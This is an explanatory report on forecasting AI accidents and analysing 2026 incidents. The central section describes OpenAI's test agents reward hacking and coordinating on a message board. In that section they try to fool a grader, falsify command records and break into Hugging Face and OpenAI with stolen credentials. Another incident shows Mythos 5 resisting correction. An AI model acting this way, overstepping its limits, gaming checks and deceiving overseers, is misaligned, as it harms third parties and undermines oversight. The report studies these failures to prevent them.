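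The curve has several weaknesses. Its keenest supporters have fitted one version to airline crashes, shuttle losses and nuclear plant operators' mistakes, but almost any falling curve would fit just two shuttle losses. The curve also assumes that risk falls smoothly, whereas Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps, mostly after NASA had learned from a disaster what was wrong. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%.

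Changes to a technology can also increase its risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the shuttle's fuel tank, more foam broke off and hit the vehicle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. A piece of foam later destroyed *Columbia*. Retraining an AI model to remove one fault could similarly introduce another.

A lower accident rate per use doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. If consequential uses of AI grew as fast as the share of American firms using it, about 50% a year, the accident rate per use would have to fall by a third each year to keep the number of accidents constant. Rockets' failure rate fell at least that fast in their early years, but the number of nuclear accidents per reactor has hardly changed since Chernobyl.

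### Technologies that never had a disaster

Any list of past disasters over-represents the technologies that had them. A forecaster who also included photocopiers, spreadsheets and microwave ovens would find a much longer average delay before the first major accident, or would be unable to calculate an average at all. Like the technologies in the table, AI has uses that can kill people, but much of its current use is closer to that of a spreadsheet.

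In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as frequent, which implies a 5% chance of one within 25 years. All the events he found were epidemics, wars or famines. Many technologies appeared over the same centuries, and none caused a catastrophe by this definition.

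Steinhardt, an AI researcher, concludes that novelty alone cannot put AI far above the historical rate. But he expects AI to add about ten percentage points to the 5% chance of the larger catastrophe, because it shares features with past causes of death on that scale. AI can copy itself and adapt, as pathogens do, and copies could be trained to coordinate, as armies are. The ten points are his judgment, and the historical data can't confirm them.

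His threshold also excludes almost everything a forecaster of first accidents cares about. One per cent of today's population is more than 80 million people, and the worst industrial accidents in history fall far below that. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also limited evidence. If 50 past technologies were comparable to AI and none caused one, the rule of three would still allow a chance of up to 6% for the next. If only a few were comparable, as Steinhardt's argument suggests, the evidence would be even weaker.

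A list of sudden accidents also misses harm that builds up slowly. CeSIA gives the examples of leaded petrol, asbestos and ozone-depleting gases, which people used widely before they understood the harm. NASA's software for mapping the ozone layer ignored measurements that differed too much from what its designers expected, which delayed the discovery of the ozone hole. Forecasters who wait for a visible AI accident could miss damage of this kind.

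### Shared faults and cheap repetition

Copies of an AI model resemble aircraft of the same type more than they resemble human drivers. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, the same flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Airlines had an excellent safety record by then, but it came mostly from older designs and gave no evidence of the new fault. After the crashes, regulators grounded every 737 MAX. A government can ground a few hundred aircraft far more easily than it can withdraw an AI model that anyone can download.

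Shared software also lets engineers correct a fault in every copy once they find it, as Cruise did with its 950 cars, which isn't possible with human drivers. AI could therefore become safer much faster than older technologies did, provided that someone notices the first failures and that they are small enough to survive.

AI systems also gain experience far faster. NASA took 30 years to fly 135 Space Shuttle missions, while a developer can run an agent thousands of times in a day. Rocket risk halved every 40 flights, but the risk from an AI system would not fall as much per run, because each rocket loss led to a long investigation and developers learn nothing from most AI runs. A system becomes safer as people understand and remove its faults, which depends on the number and skill of the investigators.

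Feynman's account of the space shuttle's engines suggests why accident investigations could be harder for AI. Engineers usually test the materials first, then the parts, and finally the whole engine, so they find most problems while they are still easy to isolate. NASA designed and assembled the shuttle's main engine all at once. When its turbine blades cracked, engineers struggled to find out why, and even a simple correction could have required redesigning the engine.

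AI developers depart even further from the usual engineering method. CeSIA points out that engineers build an aeroplane from parts they have tested and approved, whereas a model learns its own ways of doing a task during training, and its developers understand little of what it has learned. They can test and retrain the finished model, but they can rarely identify which part failed.

The shuttle engines improved despite this handicap. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers made them more reliable by studying each failure on purpose-built test equipment and inspecting the engines closely for cracks. Rocket builders have also benefited from reusing proven designs. The American Thor rocket failed in five of its first ten launches, but engineers replaced the least reliable parts in its successor, Delta, which started with a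 much better record. A new AI model may likewise inherit some of its predecessor's safety if its developer changes little, but a large jump in ability makes it more like a new rocket.

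## How AI projects went wrong in 2026

Investigators have detailed records of accidents involving boilers, reactors and space shuttles. They had few comparable records for AI until 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other people's computer systems without permission. The developers published accounts of what happened, and outside researchers spent several days inside OpenAI examining the largest case. A classification of AI failures and an old dispute about industrial accidents help explain what went wrong.

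### Robustness, specification and assurance

In *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology divide the technical failures of AI into three types. In a robustness failure, a system malfunctions because it meets unusual or unexpected conditions. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers or operators intended. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

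One accident can involve several types of failure. In Uber's 2018 crash, the software's recognition error was a robustness failure, and the safety driver's inattention was an assurance failure. The GPT-4o update that flattered users was closer to a specification failure, because the model was trained partly on users' approval, and people sometimes approve of bad advice.

In the formula at the start, poor robustness or specification raises the fault rate, while poor assurance raises the share of faults that nobody catches. But this classification doesn't explain why an organisation might carry on after seeing a fault.

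### Perrow and his critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the meltdown at Three Mile Island. He classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last and leaves little time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

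Perrow doubted that better management would solve the problem. Extra safety devices add parts, which can interact in new ways. Operators of a complex system also need freedom to improvise, but a tightly coupled system needs central control and strict procedures. He thought no organisation could fully provide both.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They found that crews on American aircraft carriers usually followed strict routines, but let whoever knew most take charge when something went wrong. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if they saw a danger. These organisations also trained constantly, used overlapping checks and treated small oddities as warnings.

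The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had exploded by accident, but he found many close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. Neither theory is easy to test, because Perrow gave no date by which an accident had to happen and the Berkeley researchers picked organisations that already had good records. The engineer Nancy Leveson added that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart.

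For AI, the dispute is about whether the people who notice an early sign of trouble will understand it and have the time and authority to act on it.

### A test with impossible tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a secret piece of text that proves success. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, as AISI did in its own tests.

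Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection but could fetch software from an internal server. The server was partly a safety measure, since agents didn't have to contact public download sites. Many of the agents used the same password for the server.

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They found that agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, which led them to the server and to one another.

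Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. Submitting one would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They then spent days trying to learn how this check worked and how to fool it, although OpenAI wasn't using one. This effort made up much of the attack on Hugging Face.

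(Words such as "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, which may not fully explain why they acted.)

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which its interface didn't allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time there. These are cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings like this more often as one training run went on.

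### Two months of warnings

On 12 May, an agent in training that needed a missing file left the first message on a shared server, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the message and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

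The agents' traffic made the server unavailable on 4 July. Responders then discovered the break-in, replaced the server, blocked the flaw and removed the shared password from new work. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) draws a similar conclusion in its title. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its staff did act in July, but they treated the event as a compromised server, a familiar problem that they knew how to fix. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why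 it mattered that the agents were communicating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Others developed rules for claiming work and vetoing risky steps. After some agents posted under the wrong names, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

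On 10 July an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next morning it used the credentials and a flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets to read secrets from the company's servers. Hundreds of other agents joined in. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator control in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. By the end they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

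The agents often wrote that this was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling the plan social engineering. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none did.

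Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI tools had flagged the intrusion. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

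Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI. Agents in new test runs had taken control of parts of its research systems and read 956 stored secrets. Some agents used keys left over from the earlier break-in. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it had seen an attacker steal them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this is how OpenAI learned it was the source of the attack.

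OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, one day after recognising it but ten days after the breach began. The disclosure might have come later if the agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI itself.

### Where someone could have broken the chain

| Link in the chain | Type of failure | What could have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles | Specification | Finding and penalising such shortcuts during training |
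| About a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved | Specification | Removing impossible tasks, or giving credit for reporting them |
| Agents from separate runs could write to the same server | Assurance | A separate, read-only source of software for each agent |
| Messages from other agents drew newcomers into the attack | Robustness | Training agents to distrust unofficial messages |
| Staff let the run continue after the alarm of 27 June | Assurance | A rule to stop first and investigate afterwards |
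| Tests resumed two days after responders found the break-in | Assurance | Waiting until staff understood the message board |
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning in time | Assurance | The monitoring that OpenAI already used for some internal coding |
| Hugging Face had exploitable flaws, and its users had exposed credentials | Outside the CSET types | Earlier repairs, and searches for leaked credentials |

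The robustness entry is the most debatable. OpenAI says the board put its models outside their normal training conditions, in which agents cooperate through an official tool. But it also says training had already reinforced the use of improvised channels, so the agents may have been doing what they had learned.

Perrow's theory fits the server well. OpenAI had installed it partly to keep agents off the public internet, but the agents used it to reach the internet and to meet one another. The attack was also tightly coupled, since agents spread through Hugging Face within hours on a weekend.

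The weeks before the attack were not tightly coupled, because two weeks passed between the alarm of 27 June and the breach, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to stop the test. On an aircraft carrier, a sailor who sees something odd on deck halts the landings before anyone has worked out the cause. OpenAI's responders saw agents passing messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated, but the test continued. For this accident, the evidence favours the Berkeley researchers. A defender of Perrow could answer that OpenAI did intervene on 5 July, and that the agents found another flaw almost as soon as the tests restarted.

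OpenAI has since adopted a rule similar to the carrier crews' rule. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and the monitoring would work less well on a model that concealed its reasoning.

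### What the outside inquiry could establish

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best independent evidence about any of the year's incidents, but its scope was narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which Fortune (2026) gives as 7–13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI responded.

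The investigators also couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several of its errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The counts of messages and agents are probably roughly correct because they come from stored records, but the findings about motives are less certain.

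The accounts differ most on the models' motives. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Hiding the test solutions would therefore remove only some of the motives for a similar attack.

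METR has called for deeper investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Other incidents

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and the newsletter Big Technology describe other cases. In the table, the delay is the time from the first known action to the first public account.

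| Agent and target | When | Setting | Immediate cause | Known harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, an outside machine | January | Hacking test | The agent broke its target and couldn't end the task | Administrator access, stolen credentials, changed settings | 7–8 months |
| Three Claude models, three organisations | April to July | Hacking tests | Unintended internet access | Unauthorised access | Up to 4 months |
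| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Hacking test | Guessed or exposed passwords | Unauthorised access | About 4 months |
| Unidentified agents, Canada's national archive | 28 May and 9 June | Unknown | Unknown | None found | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agent, Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Not stated | Actions OpenAI "did not intend" | Access to non-public files | 98 days |
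| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a company | Before August | Hacking test | Internet access and a real company's name | Changes to a database | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5, software developers | July | UK AISI's hacking test | A difficult task with open internet access | Fake identities used to push malware, which a person rejected | Weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | Sample tasks on random web pages | The agent filled in a real form | A false tip about a murder | 83 days |
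| OpenAI research agent, an outside chatbot | 20 September | Training | A gap in network controls | None reported | 5 days |

Transluce found the attempts on the Canadian site and considered them consistent with OpenAI's agents, but couldn't confidently link them to the company. Anthropic's police case had only minor effects. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

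Most of these cases took about three months or longer to become public, mainly because nobody had noticed them. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations hadn't known they had been compromised. Google confirmed its case after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Even the organisations that were broken into are therefore unreliable sources for counting incidents.

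Other delays came from how a company classified an event. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, apparently to leave information for one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had considered the wiki incident an instance of misalignment like others it had already described, whereas it had treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach and disclosed it the next day. This distinction may not help the owner of an affected website.

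EU law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

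More cases emerged in September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's. Later that month, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties whose controls its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted.

### Misconfiguration

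Critics in the industry blame many of the incidents on poor security at the AI companies. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that controlling agents is probably "as simple as engineering." Nvidia earns its money from AI development, so he has reason to be optimistic, but good evidence supports him. Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, explains that the Claude models had been wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access.

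A model that believes a target is fictional may attack it without intending to harm anyone. Building better test environments would prevent most of these attacks, and developers can do that without any advance in AI research.

This explanation fits the Hugging Face case much less well. OpenAI had not left an internet connection open by mistake, and the agents found server flaws that the server's maker didn't know about. They also knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task. A tighter network might have contained them, but it wouldn't have changed what they were trying to do. OpenAI strengthened its controls after July, but an agent still got past them in September.

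Models also behaved differently from one another once they were out. Google said that Gemini stopped when it recognised that its targets were real. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was very hard to dissuade from its attack in the UK test, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. Google was describing its own product, and the tests weren't identical. But AISI's runs showed large differences between models in the same exercise, so the environment can't explain all of the variation.

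OpenAI (2026) blamed the incidents that two outside testers reported in August on a combination of how the tests were set up and the models' growing abilities. A small gap in a network matters more when an agent can find it.

### Reward hacking

The case for reward hacking is strongest at OpenAI. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The difficulty of the tasks shouldn't have mattered much if the agents had simply liked breaking into things. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

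Anthropic's January incident began in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the run, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It left the test environment and broke into someone else's machine only after this attempt failed. A working stop command might have prevented the incident.

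Some of the behaviour at OpenAI is harder to explain as an attempt to score well. Agents gave up their own chances of success to help others. Some disabled their target programs or ended their runs early because the group might learn from the results how the scorer worked. In the simplest form of reward hacking, an agent would have used the group's discoveries and kept its own run safe. OpenAI says that training had rewarded cooperation within teams of agents, and that the habit carried over to strangers. Outside investigators haven't been able to test this explanation because they had no access to the research model and its training was outside their remit.

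The false police tip doesn't fit well either, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had no impossible problem to solve. It was inventing and performing example tasks on web pages, and it treated a form about an unsolved murder like any other form. That looks more like an ordinary specification failure, in which nobody had made clear enough which actions would affect real people.

### Loss of control

Every attack that agents carried out without instruction would count as a control incident under the American agencies' definition. "Loss of control" usually suggests something worse, in which people can't stop a system or regain authority over it.

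In July, hundreds of agents followed a coordinator that no person had appointed. They looked to the message board for permission, and some treated it as the authority to which they should report problems. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had falsified the record of some commands, although the examples found were small trials. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

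Substantial evidence also counts against the stronger reading. The agents were trying to pass a test. They aimed their deception almost entirely at automated graders and security checks, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access and decided to wait. People regained control with ordinary measures, such as cancelling passwords and switching off machines. Anthropic judged its own four incidents more severe than anything in its earlier safety reports, but not a new kind of misalignment.

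The evidence best supports reward hacking as the reason OpenAI's agents attacked, and weak containment as the reason they were able to. "Loss of control" fairly describes several days in July when OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. The term would be misleading if readers took it to mean that the agents had resisted shutdown or wanted power for its own sake.

Most of these incidents also happened with safeguards turned down. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test could fall by more than 99%. The result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. If it holds, the incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will misbehave, though customers also run far more agents than testers do.

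### The harm that investigators found

None of the accounts describes a death or an injury, and none of the known losses comes near the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The projects mostly compromised privacy and security or wasted other people's time.

Hugging Face lost control of some internal data, private code and many credentials. Agents also took private material belonging to its users, including a 731-megabyte file from one account. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. OpenAI reported that this attack did not affect its customers' data, but a wider review found 53 cases in which agents had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites at unlisted addresses.

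The Australian government said nobody's personal information had been accessed through the Medicare portal, which held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Meta's model changed records in another company's database. OpenAI's agents altered websites, some of which needed cleaning up, and in other cases may have made a service unavailable.

The harm at Hugging Face was small compared with the access the agents had gained. They held credentials for its private network, code and internal messaging, and they altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. One agent obtained a key that could restart or delete the company's working servers. It decided not to use the key for that because of the "huge ethical risks", but it continued to explore Hugging Face's systems with other stolen credentials.

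## What a first accident with deaths or very large losses could look like

No injuries have been reported from the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. The deaths that people attribute to AI mostly followed military strikes or conversations with chatbots. In each case it is hard to establish that AI was the cause, since someone who uses an AI system and then dies, or kills, might have done so without it.

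### One death

The OECD and the EU treat an incident as serious if an AI system leads to even one death, directly or indirectly. Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and families now argue in court that chatbots have led to several deaths.

The claim with the most physical evidence concerns Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026), she worried that her anti-seizure drug would affect her speech in job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o wrote a schedule for her to go from a full dose to none in about 25 days, and sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died about two days after her last dose.

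The medical examiner found that Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and according to the complaint, her blood contained far less of the drug than usual. Stopping such a drug can bring seizures back, so the taper probably contributed, although people who take their medicine also die this way. ChatGPT's part is less certain, because Wan was already worried about the drug when she first asked. But she expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times, so ChatGPT had many chances to send her to a doctor. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says the model is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising situations that may need urgent attention. If her parents' account is right, her death was an accident in the ordinary sense, because nobody wanted it to happen.

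Causation is harder to prove in lawsuits over suicides, because a suicide rarely has a single cause. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his life. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a family's claim that police identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. Such support from an official body would be unusual, but this account of the police's view comes from the family, who are suing. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI on the same day.

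In other cases, a user killed someone else. In February 2026, an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and the provincial government allege that OpenAI was negligent. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her decision was about secrecy and did not settle what caused the shooting. The shooter chose to kill, so a forecaster of accidents should count this case separately from a drug error, even if a court finds OpenAI negligent.

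Individual cases also can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users resembled the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. An increase of 1% would mean about 720 more deaths, far above California's threshold of 50. But nobody could identify which deaths were the additional ones, and they wouldn't meet the law's requirement that the deaths come from a single incident. A decrease of 1% would be just as hard to detect.

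### More than 50 deaths

Military strikes are the only known events that might pass this threshold. In *AI Is Already Killing People* (2026), an opinion piece in the American magazine Reason, Matthew Petti writes that the US military used an AI system to select more than 1,000 targets in its opening attack on Iran. One strike in that attack hit an elementary school in a former Iranian navy building in Minab and killed 150 people.

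The death toll at the school is well above 50, but there is no public proof that an AI error caused it. Some journalists at first suspected that AI had picked the school, but leaks from the military's investigation suggest that human negligence played a major role and that officials ignored warnings. Software may still have contributed, since people who must approve a thousand targets quickly have less time to check each one.

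In the documentary *NAZA*, Israeli intelligence officers describe using AI to find and kill Palestinians in Gaza, including civilians. The Israeli military denies the allegations. If the officers are right, AI contributed to many deaths, but mostly by doing what commanders wanted. Petti similarly argues that military AI in general is a tool that lets governments do what they already wanted to do. A strike would be an AI accident only if the software misidentified a person or object and the attackers relied on the error.

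Most definitions wouldn't count these deaths anyway. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems, and California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Laws and incident counts therefore cover military uses of AI worst, even though these are the uses most likely to have contributed to mass deaths.

### A billion dollars

No publicly known AI fault has clearly caused $1 billion in damage. One of the closest cases is Zillow, an American property company that bought thousands of homes partly based on software's predictions of house prices. In 2021 it stopped buying and expected losses of more than $500 million. The predictions were wrong, but managers had decided how heavily to rely on them, and house prices were unusually hard to predict at the time.

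A much larger loss came in January 2025, when technology shares lost around $1 trillion in value as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek. A reader commenting on *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts, wondered whether this would count as a disaster. It shouldn't, because the model worked as its developer intended and shares fell because investors changed their minds about other companies.

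Fraud shows how much the "single incident" condition matters. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). AI may have contributed to a good deal of those losses, but they came from a very large number of separate thefts, and the criminals intended the harm.

### An agent deletes a provider's data

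An accident that passed the higher thresholds would probably need several ordinary failures at once. Arnold and Toner's 2021 brief names five conditions that make severe accidents more likely: competitive pressure, complex systems, operation too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of the same model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) cautions that the most likely catastrophes are hard to predict because they depend on how people build AI into important systems. The cases below are therefore examples of how a fault could lead to a large accident, and a real accident may combine parts of several.

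Suppose a company that stores records for thousands of firms lets an AI agent clear out old test data. The agent mistakes live records for test records and deletes them. Software that keeps several data centres identical repeats the deletion in all of them within seconds. If the agent's account also controls the backups, those can be lost too.

Most of these steps have already happened separately. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. In April 2022 staff at Atlassian, which makes project management software, ran an ordinary script with the wrong list of identifiers. The script deleted the sites of 775 customers, some of whom waited two weeks to get them back. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian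 pension fund with more than 600,000 members, in both places where Google kept it. UniSuper also had backups with another company.

Losses would reach $1 billion if 50,000 firms lost $20,000 each. That would probably require a very large provider and a failure of the backups. Corrupted data could be worse than deleted data. If an AI agent changed one in every 10,000 patient allergy records or account balances, the errors might go unnoticed for months while each new backup preserved them.

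Logs normally record which account deleted the data, so investigators could identify the agent quickly. They would find it much harder to agree on who was to blame. The provider might blame the model, and the model's developer might blame whoever gave it permission to delete live records.

### Trading agents make the same mistake

If many banks and funds used agents that ran on the same model, the agents could all treat the same false report as true and sell. This would push prices down and force investors who had borrowed money to sell as well. For this to do lasting damage, the firms would need to hold similar investments, rely on borrowed money, and trade faster than their staff or the exchanges could stop them.

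Two financial events from before modern AI agents come close to this kind of accident. In August 2007 several funds that used similar mathematical strategies lost large sums within days, probably because sales by one fund drove down the prices of shares that others also held. In April 2013 someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Computers and people immediately sold shares, and the companies in the S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion in value before prices recovered a few minutes later.

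The size of such an accident is easy to exaggerate. Most of the second figure, $136 billion, was a brief change in price, and many of those who sold too cheaply lost what the buyers gained. A more realistic first accident is a permanent loss at one firm, as when a faulty program cost Knight Capital over $400 million in 2012. The loss could pass $1 billion if the positions were larger or several firms made the same mistake.

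Exchanges record every order, but not the reason for it. American regulators took almost five months to report on the Flash Crash of 2010. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader, whom the report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash. If AI agents were trading, investigators would also have to distinguish a flaw in a shared model from a reasonable reaction that many traders had at the same time.

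### A faulty update reaches patients or passengers

Arnold and Toner imagine a maker of driverless taxis that trains its cars to brake when they detect a face close to the windscreen. The feature works on the test track, so the company installs it in every car. Then buses appear with a singer's face on the side, and the taxis brake abruptly beside them, causing thousands of collisions. The scenario draws on a real case from 2018, in which a Chinese facial recognition system mistook a face in a bus advertisement for a person.

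An accident like this requires a fault that testers missed, an update that reaches all copies at once, and no quick way to reverse it. An accident without AI met all three conditions in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small group of customers first, it would probably have found the fault before most of the damage was done.

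In medicine, the deaths could build up slowly. Suppose an updated tool makes a million dosing recommendations a week and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If pharmacists catch 99% of those, 10 dangerous doses reach patients each week. If one in 10 of them is fatal, more than 50 people would die in about a year. The victims would be in many hospitals, and most would already have been ill. Between 1985 and 1987, software faults caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. The manufacturer at first refused to believe its machine could be responsible.

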